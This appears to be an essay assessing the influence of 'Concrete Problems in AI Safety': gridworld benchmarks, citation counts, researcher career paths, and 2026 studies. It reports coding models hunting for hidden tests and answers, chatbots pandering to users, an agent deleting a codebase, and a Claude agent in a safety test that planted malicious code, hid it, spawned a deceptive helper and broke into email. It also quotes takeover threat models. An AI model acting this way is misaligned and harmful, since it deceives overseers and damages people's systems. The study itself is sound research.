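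| NeurIPS, ML Safety | 2022 | None | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety |
| IJCAI, AISafety | August 2024 | All except safe exploration | A list of 21 topics |
| AAAI, alignment track | January 2026 | Scalable oversight | Eight topics, including superintelligence |
| ICML, Trustworthy AI for Good | July 2026 | None | Safe models, social good, information, institutions |
| UAI, Safe AI | August 2026 | Reward hacking, safe exploration, distributional shift | Foundations, robustness, auditing, deployment |

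No organisers used all five of the paper's problem names, and side effects are missing from all three calls for 2026. Three calls are too few to establish a trend, but the reading courses also gave side effects little time.

### Building on it: AI Safety Gridworlds

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments as well as naming problems, and some people took them up quickly. On the day of the paper's release, OpenAI announced that some of the problems were already being built into OpenAI Gym, its free collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. In 2017, DeepMind made the most thorough early attempt to turn the list into tests.

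Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, observed that shared test sets had sped up other parts of machine learning and that AI safety had no comprehensive one. They built worlds on grids of at most ten by ten squares, where an agent can only move up, down, left or right. They argued that an agent that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. The set covers eight problems, four of which match those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

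| Problem | What the agent faces | Match in the 2016 paper | Earlier work credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A box is in the way and can get stuck for good | Side effects | The paper itself |
| Reward gaming | A boat can score without finishing a lap; a bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered | Reward hacking | OpenAI's article on the boat race |
| Distributional shift | A bridge over lava moves after training | Distributional shift | A 2009 work |
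| Safe exploration | A robot that water would break has to cross an island | Safe exploration | A 2014 survey |
| Safe interruptibility | A button disables the off-switch | None | A 2016 paper |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings punishment only when someone is watching | None | A 2017 work |
| Self-modification | Drinking whisky makes the agent act mostly at random | None | None |
| Adversaries | An opponent hides the reward where the agent is least likely to look | None | Works from 2002 and 2013 |

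Leike and colleagues credited the paper directly for only one problem, side effects. Their boat example comes from an article that Amodei wrote with Jack Clark, so he contributed to a second problem. For the other two matching problems, they cited research from before 2016. They left out scalable oversight because it was harder to express as a gridworld, not because they thought it unimportant. OpenAI Gym had a few tasks on scalable oversight, but all of them involved balancing a pole on a cart, which Amodei and colleagues had suggested as a starting point.

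The main addition was a second score. The agent sees each gridworld's reward function but not its performance function, which measures what the designers want. The two scores can differ in the side-effects world, where the agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per step. A box stands in the way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, nobody can get it out again, so the performance score drops by ten.

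Suppose the careless route takes five steps and leaves the box in a corner, while the careful route takes seven and leaves the box where the agent could still push it back. The agent earns 50 − 5 = 45 points for the careless route and 50 − 7 = 43 for the careful one, so it learns the careless route. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for leaving the box in the corner, so the careless route scores 35 and the careful one still scores 43. A researcher can now measure the harm and compare two proposed remedies by how much of the lost performance each recovers.

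This scoring also gave Leike and colleagues an exact way to sort problems. If the two functions are identical, they call it a robustness problem, because the agent has the right objective but something else makes it hard to achieve. If the functions differ, they call it a specification problem. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar distinction in words, between wrong objectives and faulty learning. Ortega, who co-wrote the Gridworlds paper, added assurance to these two categories in a blog post a year later. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore probably had some influence on the ICLR organisers' scheme through the Gridworlds, though their call names neither.

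Leike and colleagues also changed what counts as a side effect. Amodei and colleagues had started from a penalty for any change to the environment, but in the gridworld the agent may move the box as long as it could move it back. This avoids penalising harmless changes, but it would also excuse reversible but annoying ones, such as a robot leaving every office door open. Leike and colleagues discussed three proposals from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": comparing the robot's effects with those of doing nothing, limiting its influence, and treating the stated reward as uncertain evidence about the true one. They found difficulties with each and suggested measuring whether the agent can still return to an earlier state. Later work on relative reachability developed that idea.

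"AI Safety Gridworlds" covers only half of the distributional shift problem described in "Concrete Problems". The agent trains with a bridge over lava in one place, then passes the test if it can get across when the bridge is one square higher or lower. "Concrete Problems" put more weight on whether a system recognises that its training hasn't prepared it for a situation. The gridworld agent cannot report doubt, because all it can do is move in one of four directions.

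To test existing methods, Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score. As Leike and colleagues acknowledged, this was no surprise, since neither algorithm had any way of finding out the hidden score. The experiment showed that the problems were easy to reproduce, but it did not test a solution.

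Unlike "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", "AI Safety Gridworlds" says openly that Leike and colleagues chose its problems with very powerful agents in mind, including AGI. They compared one of these problems, the absent supervisor, to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests and to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to need to. Two of the people who worked on the Gridworlds, though, Leike and Krakovna, had put "Concrete Problems" on their reading lists.

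### What the citation total measures

An online review of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", undated but written no later than August 2025, lists 3,661 Google Scholar citations for the paper, an average of about 400 a year since June 2016. The average doesn't show how citations changed from year to year. Machine learning grew so much over the period that even a steady share of the literature would have meant more citations each year.

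Other databases give different totals because they cover different sources. Google Scholar searches the open web and includes theses, reports and preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal publication. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free databases, depend more on records from publishers and preprint servers and on reference lists that their software can extract, so they usually find fewer citations. Duplicates can also inflate a total. A citing paper may exist as both a preprint and a conference paper, and a database that fails to match the two will count it twice. A total is therefore only meaningful with the name of the database and a date.

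Semantic Scholar also uses software to label many citations as background, method or result, based on the surrounding sentence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows why such labels would be more useful than a citation total. In it, Leike and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at least seven times. The first is a background citation in a list of four research agendas. Five of the others are about side effects, where they use its example of the box and the vase and examine its proposals. A citation total counts all of these as one, the same as it would for a paper that cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only once, in a list of agendas.

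Most of the 3,661 citations are probably background citations, because the paper offers problems and suggestions rather than an algorithm or a dataset that people would cite when they used it. This is an inference from the type of paper, and estimating a percentage would require checking a sample of the citations.

If thousands of authors cite a paper as background in their opening paragraphs, it is highly visible, and they expect readers to accept it as a reference for the problems it describes. But authors often copy references from other papers, so a citation doesn't prove that anyone read the work. It is even weaker evidence that a teacher assigned it or that somebody changed careers because of it.

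The same caution applies to citation rankings. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, collected research on the safety of transformative AI and listed the most cited papers for each year from 2016 to 2020. They aimed for nearly complete coverage of formal research from organisations with a safety focus, about 360 items. They warned that citations at best measure how much a paper is discussed, and compared them to trending topics on Twitter. They also found that a paper's rank depended heavily on what else they included, because work on the edge of the subject, such as research on self-driving cars, has a wider audience and can dominate the list.

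Riedel and Deibel's rules for inclusion suit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" unusually well. A paper had to be motivated by concern about transformative AI, but it did not have to say so, because they did not want to penalise authors who left the subject out for the sake of appearances. Amodei's account of "Concrete Problems" comes close to describing such an omission.

Their method of sharing out credit suits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" less well. They divided each paper's citations equally among the safety organisations that employed or funded its authors. Their list included OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, whose grant programme had supported Christiano, but not Google Brain, which employed three of the six authors. Much or all of the credit for a paper led from Google would therefore go to OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute.

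More recent studies map subjects instead of ranking papers. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness includes much of distributional shift, and reward learning bears on reward hacking and scalable oversight, but no area is devoted to side effects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, using only their titles and abstracts. Their method can detect the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* in work that never cites it, but it misses most citations because authors rarely put those in an abstract.

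## Did it draw empirical researchers into the field?

At least one researcher found his first project in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and many others read it as they were entering the field. There is much less evidence that it made anyone want to work on AI safety. Researchers who describe how they got there mostly credit a book, a careers website, a friend or a job, and the surveys of the field have not compared people who read the paper with similar people who didn't.

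Someone who says that the paper "drew people in" could mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What could be mistaken for support |
|---|---|---|
| It made people want to work on safety | Someone with no earlier interest names it as the reason for a change of mind | Someone already worried about AI reads it and then changes career |
| It turned people who were already concerned towards experiments | Someone moves from theory or philosophy to empirical work and says the paper was why | Someone moves because a laboratory is hiring engineers |
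| It gave people a first project | A newcomer's early work takes up one of its problems and says so | A newcomer's early work cites it as background |
| Entrants read it | Reading notes, course records or a survey | Very little, but this could be true even if the paper had no effect |

### Two people who opened the paper

A doctoral student who moved into AI safety in 2018 described what he used the paper for. He had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning, and had come to think that AI was dangerous, but he assumed he would have to study for years before he could help. Then he saw that CHAI offered a summer internship that required a research proposal. He had not yet read any results in AI safety.

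He sat down with all 29 pages of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and picked the problem he found most interesting. After about twenty minutes of thinking, he had an idea. He suspected it was old or wrong, so he tried to break it, then wrote code and ran experiments, and the results supported it. In his approach to side effects, which he called whitelist learning, the agent learns which kinds of change are acceptable and avoids the rest. He proposed it to CHAI, which accepted him for the summer.

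This is good evidence that a newcomer could quickly get a first project from the paper. He already cared about safety, so it isn't evidence that the paper made him care. An acquaintance in the field, not the paper, prompted him to leave his old research by asking why he was still working on molecules. He had no good answer, and after a difficult few weeks he gave up a paid research position and changed supervisor.

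The same man is one of eleven researchers profiled in *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of career interviews. That shorter account says that reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017 convinced him AI safety was a big problem, and it doesn't mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Both accounts can be true, since *Superintelligence* may have persuaded him and "Concrete Problems" may have given him something to work on. But an interviewer who asks only what convinced people will tend to miss the paper's main strength, which was giving researchers something to work on.

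A data scientist in Finland got much less out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In 2019, a member of her effective altruism group recommended Christiano's papers, and she found this one by searching for his name. She already built machine learning systems for a living, and the paper struck her as a superficial list of good practice, such as choosing good reward functions and using representative data. She took it for philosophy because she saw no mathematics in it, although the part on distributional shift has some. She expected companies to solve these problems anyway, because they needed to.

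Amodei and colleagues had left out superintelligence so that people like her would find the problems reasonable. She did, and so she saw nothing to worry about. A text with a stronger argument might not have convinced her either. When she finally finished *Superintelligence* in 2021, parts of it seemed so strange that she took the danger less seriously. She much preferred Russell's *Human Compatible*, which connects the danger to systems already in use. Even after taking AGI Safety Fundamentals, she had no settled opinion.

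### What other researchers credit

Of the eleven researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, three named *Superintelligence* as particularly important in their decision to enter the field, and three named material from 80,000 Hours. All eleven knew the effective altruism or rationality movements, and many had attended a programme for early-career researchers at an organisation such as MIRI or CHAI. The interviewer warned that the sample was not random and left out people who had tried to enter the field and failed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was not among the influential reading, but given these limits, that is only weak evidence that it did not draw researchers into the field.

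Some individual stories are more informative. Ondrej Bajgar became convinced of AI's importance through Tim Urban's illustrated essay, which Krakovna had put on her list for beginners. He grew worried only later, when his job took him to the big AI conferences and he saw how little attention people paid to long-term effects. Ethan Perez began machine learning research because 80,000 Hours had suggested it could be valuable, and moved closer to safety during his doctorate, particularly after reading "AI Safety via Debate". Christiano and Amodei, who had also co-written "Concrete Problems", wrote that 2018 paper with Geoffrey Irving. Perez's story is evidence that the two drew a machine learning researcher towards safety, but through a later paper that proposed a method.

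In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed two engineers who had left doctorates and gone to work at AI laboratories. One of them, Daniel Ziegler, became interested in AI safety through effective altruism. He started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford but went on leave after two weeks, partly because he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make a difference. He then spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He and a housemate worked through a list of about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning, reading one or two a day, and he reproduced a few in code.

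The list came from Josh Achiam, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, and the episode notes link to it as "Key Papers in Deep RL". The version in OpenAI's free course includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but is about twice as long as the list Ziegler remembered, so he must have used a shorter version or only part of it. It is unclear from the interview whether "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was among his fifty papers.

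The answer would change little about his case. Ziegler had already decided to work on safety and was practising the coding he needed for the job. He chose OpenAI's safety team because its approach looked the most promising to him and he could join an existing research plan instead of inventing one. He explained the field to Wiblin much as the paper does, separating the problem of giving a system the right objective from that of pursuing it robustly, and used safe exploration as an example of the second. But he had been on the team for about four months by then and could easily have learned this from his colleagues.

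Catherine Olsson took a job at OpenAI before she had thought much about AI risk. She had found her doctorate in computational neuroscience solitary and slow, so she wrote to Greg Brockman, whom she knew a little from university, and asked whether his new company had any jobs. It was hiring software engineers. Some of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she was curious, but she also thought machine learning was a good career move. After she arrived, she noticed how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, which made her want to steer her own work towards it.

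Olsson, who had moved to Google Brain by the time of the interview, also described a gap that the paper might have filled. She told listeners who had come through effective altruism that the ideas in *Superintelligence*, or whatever they had read first, were "quite far removed from the actual work". She advised people to take the smallest practical step towards machine learning, such as a statistics class or a software job at a company that used it, but didn't recommend a research agenda. Ziegler went further and advised building the algorithms straight away.

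Irpan's (2024) account of why he was moving to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years in robotics, *Switching to AI Safety*, suggests that experimental work can attract people whom theory has put off. In the early 2010s, safety research seemed to him to consist of idealised agents and complexity theory. He enjoyed the mathematics but doubted that any of it would matter. By 2024, plenty of other safety work suited his skills. He also wanted a change, and he expected AI agents that act through software to arrive before capable robots.

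Irpan doesn't mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", though two of his reasons for concern are close to its themes. He writes that it's easy to optimise something other than what you want, and easy to miss a case in which a system will behave badly. He adds that people run into the first problem all the time, so he may well have learned about it from his own work. The paper could have influenced him indirectly by encouraging the experimental work he later found attractive. But eight years of other research came in between, and nobody can say how much of it would have happened without the paper.

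### Recruits who would not call themselves recruits

Career stories may also miss some of the people whom the paper influenced. In a discussion summarised in Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei argued that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning research, even for someone who ignored the long-term danger, because this would ground the work and show researchers whether they were making progress. His main example was goals. He said researchers had mostly worked on getting systems to predict and act, usually on tasks with easily stated goals, such as winning at Go. Before AI became much more capable, he wanted them to catch up on goals that are hard to put into a formula.

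Kaufman was already looking into the risk from superintelligence when he sought Amodei out, and he noted that the argument matched doubts he had had since 2015 about mathematical safety research. His account therefore doesn't show anyone changing direction. But if Amodei's plan worked, a researcher might read the paper and start studying how to learn rewards from people without ever thinking of this as entering AI safety. Interviews with safety researchers, or a survey sent to them, would miss such a person.

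"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had been out for three years when AI Impacts spoke with Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at CHAI, in August 2019 (*Conversation with Adam Gleave*). He said that people who had never heard of AI safety were doing the vast majority of the relevant research. He gave the example of someone who can't get a robot to do what they want and so invents a better way for it to learn by imitation. These people might have worked on the same problems anyway, and Gleave didn't know whether encouragement made a difference. He wondered whether writing more position papers or training more graduate students could change the direction of research, and said he would love someone to study it.

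### Why counting readers is not enough

Newcomers still read the paper. By August 2025, Eddy, a computer science undergraduate at the University of Illinois, had published a long review that calls it a cornerstone of the field. The review appeared in *AI Safety Digest*, a blog documenting Eddy's "journey into AI safety research". Another newcomer, in notes from 2026, calls the paper foundational, says that much has changed since, and misdates it to 2015. Both studied the paper with some care, but Eddy at least was already entering the field.

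The Finnish data scientist found the same pattern when she asked her friends what they had read before they became convinced that AI was a serious risk. The most common answer was that they had always thought it important and interesting, and had started reading for that reason.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 machine learning students go on to work in AI safety, and that 80 of those 100 have read the paper. Suppose also that somebody has found out how many of the other 900 have read it.

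| Invented figures | Read the paper | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 800 |
| Entered AI safety | 80 | 20 |
| Share who entered | 40% | 2.5% |

Readers were sixteen times as likely as non-readers to enter the field, but the table above could look exactly the same if the paper had no effect. Suppose that 200 of the students were interested in safety before they read anything. Of these, 160 looked up a reading list and found the paper, and 40 did not. Another 40 students with no interest in safety happened to read it too. Half of the interested students entered the field whatever they had read, which makes 80 of the 160 readers and 20 of the 40 non-readers. None of the uninterested students entered, which gives the totals in the table.

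Suppose instead that a teacher chose the 200 readers at random. They would have been about as interested beforehand as everyone else, so only about 2.5% of them, or five people, would have entered the field without the paper. Since 80 of them entered, the paper brought in about 75. The table would still be the same, including the headline figure that 80 of 100 entrants had read the paper.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to know how interested people were before they read the paper, or why they read it. In the case where the paper had no effect, comparing only the interested students would show that, because half of them entered the field, both among those who had read the paper and among those who hadn't.

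Most people who found the paper through a reading list were probably already interested in AI safety. Leike wrote his syllabus for people who were planning to work in the field, and someone who opened CHAI's bibliography usually had a reason to. The paper could still have had some effect, since a list of manageable problems could have persuaded a student who was wavering. Required reading in a general course would be a fairer test, because it would reach some students who would never have looked for the paper. DeChant's 2018 session at Columbia came fairly close, although his students had chosen a course with AI safety in its title.

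### What the surveys asked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, avoided part of this problem by choosing the readers themselves. They contacted randomly selected authors from three large machine learning conferences in 2021 and paid them to take part in a pilot survey. About 28 people spent roughly three and a half hours reading or watching eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

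"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was not one of the eight texts and talks, but three of its authors had written or given one. The eight are listed here from most to least preferred.

| Order | Author | Text or talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | "More Is Different for AI", introduction and first three posts |
| 2 | Vael Gates | A talk on what AI researchers think about current and future AI |
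| 3 | Sam Bowman | An essay on why language researchers should engage with safety |
| 4 | John Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | A talk on current work in alignment |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | An essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | A talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power |

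The exact order is not very reliable. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 out of 7 for how much people liked them, and Gates's talk averaged 5.4. A reader of the study calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time even if people liked the two equally. Everyone had the same suggested reading order, with Russell and Bowman first and Schulman last, so earlier texts could have affected the ratings of later ones. Participants also knew who had written each text, and Gates was running the survey.

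In written comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on existential risk. They asked for experimental evidence and for realistic rather than speculative material. Amodei and colleagues had written for almost exactly these tastes. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical primers and more "collections of problems that ML researchers can begin to address immediately", which describes the 2016 paper well. But Gates and Burns had chosen their materials partly for brevity, and the paper's 29 dense pages would have been hard to fit in.

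The study therefore supports the authors' judgement about tone, but it gives little evidence about recruitment. In the discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, several people pointed out that nobody had measured whether the texts changed anyone's mind. One suspected that Steinhardt's posts did well because they argued for nothing controversial, and guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. The data scientist in Finland had reacted to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in much the same way. Others replied that an uncontroversial introduction might make people more open to stronger arguments months later, though Gates and Burns had no data on that either.

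A larger version of Gates and Burns's design could properly test whether the paper draws researchers into safety. The experimenters would give it to half of a random sample of conference authors and an unrelated paper to the other half, then check a few years later who had published on safety. But career changes are rare. If 1% of the authors would have moved into safety anyway and the paper doubled that share, the study would need about 2,300 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Gates and Burns had 28 in total.

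Surveys of people who are already interested in AI safety are easier to run, but the results depend heavily on where the organisers advertise. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* compares several of them. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, had spread its survey as widely as it could. But someone involved in the survey commented on the analysis that, judging by when the answers arrived, about half of the respondents had probably come from the audience of the YouTube presenter Rob Miles. If that survey had asked people how they discovered the field, Miles would have looked very important, at least partly because he had told his viewers about the survey.

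Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, collected data from about 125 alignment researchers on their backgrounds, personality traits and opinions. This helps to describe who entered the field but not why, and it offers no comparison with people who stayed away. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, a call for responses, was more relevant because it asked people about their first exposure to AI safety. But it too was aimed at people who were already engaged, with a survey of outsiders planned for later.

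### Friends, jobs, grants and ChatGPT

There is better evidence for the effect of personal contact than for the effect of the paper. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks from advanced systems. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% said five or six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These answers were self-reported, some researchers may have wanted to please the interviewer, and people can change their beliefs without changing their careers. But nobody seems to have done even a follow-up like this with readers of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

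Many of the career stories also involve conversations. The student who took his first project from the paper changed fields after an acquaintance asked him a question. A doctoral student in logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, said he would not have taken AI safety seriously as a research area without his talks with an older student. Hendrycks, who later led the successor to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", went into AI in his first year of college because someone suggested it.

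Empirical research needs salaries and computing power, so jobs are the most direct explanation for its growth. In late 2018, Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that OpenAI's safety team had about six people, with a couple more about to join. The team had just opened a position for a software engineer, who needed no machine learning experience and would have plenty to do, such as building a website to collect judgements from people or making experiments run faster. MIRI was also hiring software engineers. Wiblin and Harris linked to the job pages of DeepMind and OpenAI in their notes to the earlier episode with Leike, a few lines above the link to the paper.

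It's hard to treat these jobs as a cause separate from the paper, because Amodei led the team that Ziegler had joined. The paper may have helped him win support for the team. Or he might have built it without publishing the paper, which would then look prophetic without having changed the direction in which the field grew. Wiblin's 2017 interview with Amodei covered both the paper and jobs in the field, so a listener who then changed career could not easily say which had mattered.

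Grants helped some people make the change. Wiblin told listeners in 2018 that a programme called Effective Altruism Grants might cover their living expenses while they retrained. John Wentworth, one of the eleven researchers in the career interviews, left a job at a start-up that year and received a grant to work on AI safety, though his research was theoretical. Grants seem to have been a less common route than employment. Of the 61 people who answered a survey for AGI Safety Fundamentals, the vast majority said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two said they would seek funding. Some of those fellowships would also have depended on grants.

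Videos reached far more people than any course. In November 2023, Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers and his most popular video had about 600,000 views, according to soroushjp in *Education advocacy for AI safety*. Yudkowsky's writings first convinced Miles to take the subject seriously, but the channel includes a series that explains "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" one problem at a time. Some viewers therefore learned its ideas without reading the paper, and might credit Miles or no one if asked what they had read.

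Public attention after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably accounts for much of the recent growth. Most of the dedicated university courses started after that release, which came more than six years after the paper. Irpan had once hoped that releasing AI products for low-stakes uses would give researchers the data they needed to make AI safer. ChatGPT was such a release, and his disappointment at how little safety research followed was one reason he began working on safety himself.

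ChatGPT can't explain why people entered the field before its release, when OpenAI's safety team, ICLR's 2019 workshop and AGI Safety Fundamentals had already started. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a more plausible influence on those years, but so are several events close to its publication. *Superintelligence* came out two years before the paper, and OpenAI and CHAI both opened within about six months of the paper's release. Even a precise count of how many people entered the field each year could not separate their effects.

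## Is it still a good first reading?

A few pages of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still make a good first reading, but the whole paper no longer does. All five of its problems remain open, and students can now find some of them in tools they use every day. But a newcomer who read nothing else would learn very little about deliberate misuse, models that behave differently when they are being tested, or the companies that use AI, and wouldn't learn why one of the paper's authors now thinks AI could kill a great many people.

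Sceptics can still accept the paper's examples, and students can still try its smaller experiments themselves. The paper's age is now an advantage too, because students can check its predictions. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as researchers relied more on reinforcement learning, as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, and as systems acted with less human supervision. All three trends have continued. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report that the use of AI agents rose sharply during 2025 and that their autonomy rose alongside it.

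### Reward hacking in language models

Developers often train coding models on tasks from real software projects. The model is rewarded if its code passes a set of tests, so finding someone else's solution earns the same reward as working one out. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading models on unseen problems in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway. They searched the project's history for the programmers' own fix, then the files where the version-control system stores old code, and then the whole machine for a newer copy of the project or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some models went much further than others.

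Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because companies keep their training methods secret. One remedy Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 was to use methods from computer security to isolate an agent from its reward signal. Gui's environment did something similar, and it kept the answers safe, but the models still tried to get them.

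Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the problem under more controlled conditions. They turned DeepMind's safety gridworlds into text, told four language models which moves were available but not what the task was, and scored each model over 100 runs. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off an arrow that gave points instead of going round the course, and averaged about 13 points on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, completed its laps and averaged 48, close to the maximum.

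Some of these failures happened because the models didn't know the task. A version of the Qwen model without the long reasoning averaged −9 at first and 22 after Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, but it still did much worse than the reasoning model, which had received no such hint. Çağatan and Zhao then trained several smaller models directly on the visible reward. The visible score rose, while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. These models were competent enough from the start to find a behavior that earned visible reward, and they settled on it before trying anything safer. All the models in the study are small or older than the best of late 2026, so the results don't show how often the leading systems would do the same.

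Chatbots can also exploit a reward that comes from people. According to Casper and colleagues, a chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions, and they link this behaviour to mental health crises and suicides. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later developed the standard method of training models on people's ratings. He spoke in Toronto in November 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, Field (2026) reports that both called the method a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping.

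### Scalable oversight, tested on people

Researchers now cite the paper for the harder version of scalable oversight that the reading courses teach, which is supervising systems that may be more capable than the supervisor. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) and a 2026 study of debate between AI systems both credit the paper with this problem. A student who goes back to the original will find an example about a robot and a busy office manager, and may wonder why the paper is considered important.

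For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, taking three turns of at most 100 words. A human judge chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read the debate and chose again. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general subject, so that the results would measure the effect of the debate rather than what people already knew.

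Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Carro and colleagues compared this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether true or false, and the judge asks it questions. Accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. People seem to have benefited only when they heard both sides.

The effect is promising but small. The judges ended up only a little more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. The study used 507 human judgements across five experiments, but the percentages for the main result are consistent with a group of just 92 people, with 38 right at first and 53 right at the end. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. A weighted vote among several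 judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. The difference between human and AI judges matters because, according to Casper and colleagues, the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and nobody has verified that the overseers are trustworthy. They also warn that better oversight methods could help companies build systems that people can no longer monitor, which a beginner wouldn't learn from the 2016 paper.

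Debate may help with reward hacking too. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues cite the first evidence, from 2026, that training models through debate reduces it. They also cite an experiment in which a weaker AI judged the debates during training. The debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is itself a form of reward hacking.

### Side effects, shift and exploration

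Lost data is the modern equivalent of the broken vase. Casper and colleagues mention an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. In the gridworld about side effects, where an agent can get a box permanently stuck, all four of Çağatan and Zhao's models scored between 6 and 10 points higher on the visible reward than on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao did not consider this gap large, but the penalty for a box stuck in a corner is only ten points, so the models probably left it somewhere bad on most runs.

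Researchers are also still working on the kind of remedy the paper proposed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* combines methods for making agents act cautiously, first developed in toy worlds, with statistical techniques that give formal guarantees. The aim is to check language-model agents while they are in use.

The gridworld test for distributional shift measured how well a language model reads a grid more than how it copes with change. The agent has to cross a bridge over lava after the bridge has moved, but the four models tested had not trained on the old layout, so they had no learned route to unlearn. All four averaged below zero, where the maximum is about 40. In one run, GPT-5-mini walked into the lava because it misjudged which column the gap was in.

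Casper and colleagues treat robustness mostly as resistance to deliberate attacks, citing a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. They also point out that a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, an example that would have suited the 2016 paper.

Safe exploration looks nearly solved, at least at small scale. All four models came close to the maximum score in the world where water would destroy the robot. The Singapore document has no heading for safe exploration, and its nearest equivalents are "sandboxing", which limits what an agent can affect, and trials that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do.

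### Would a newcomer learn why it could be fatal?

A safety test in 2026 shows how little we can learn about exploration from an island on a grid. Christiano described the test in Toronto, and Field retells it. To complete a challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a person got in the way, the agent hid what it had done. It then created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the email account of the code's maintainer.

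The cleaning robot example doesn't prepare a reader for the Claude agent, which lied to someone. The robot breaks a vase only because its formula gives the vase no value. People who worry most about catastrophe could therefore object that a newcomer might learn all five failures without learning why they could be fatal or reading about a capable system that deceives.

Christiano comes closest to making this objection, although his lectures were about AI, not what beginners should read. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue goals and nobody, not even a president, would be more able to stop them than a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the survivors could not keep their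 environment habitable.

According to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single approach in use today has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. If this is right, a student who solved the kind of reward hacking now seen in coding models would mainly have delayed the larger problem. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five problems without ranking them or saying what is at stake, so a reader could not infer this from the paper.

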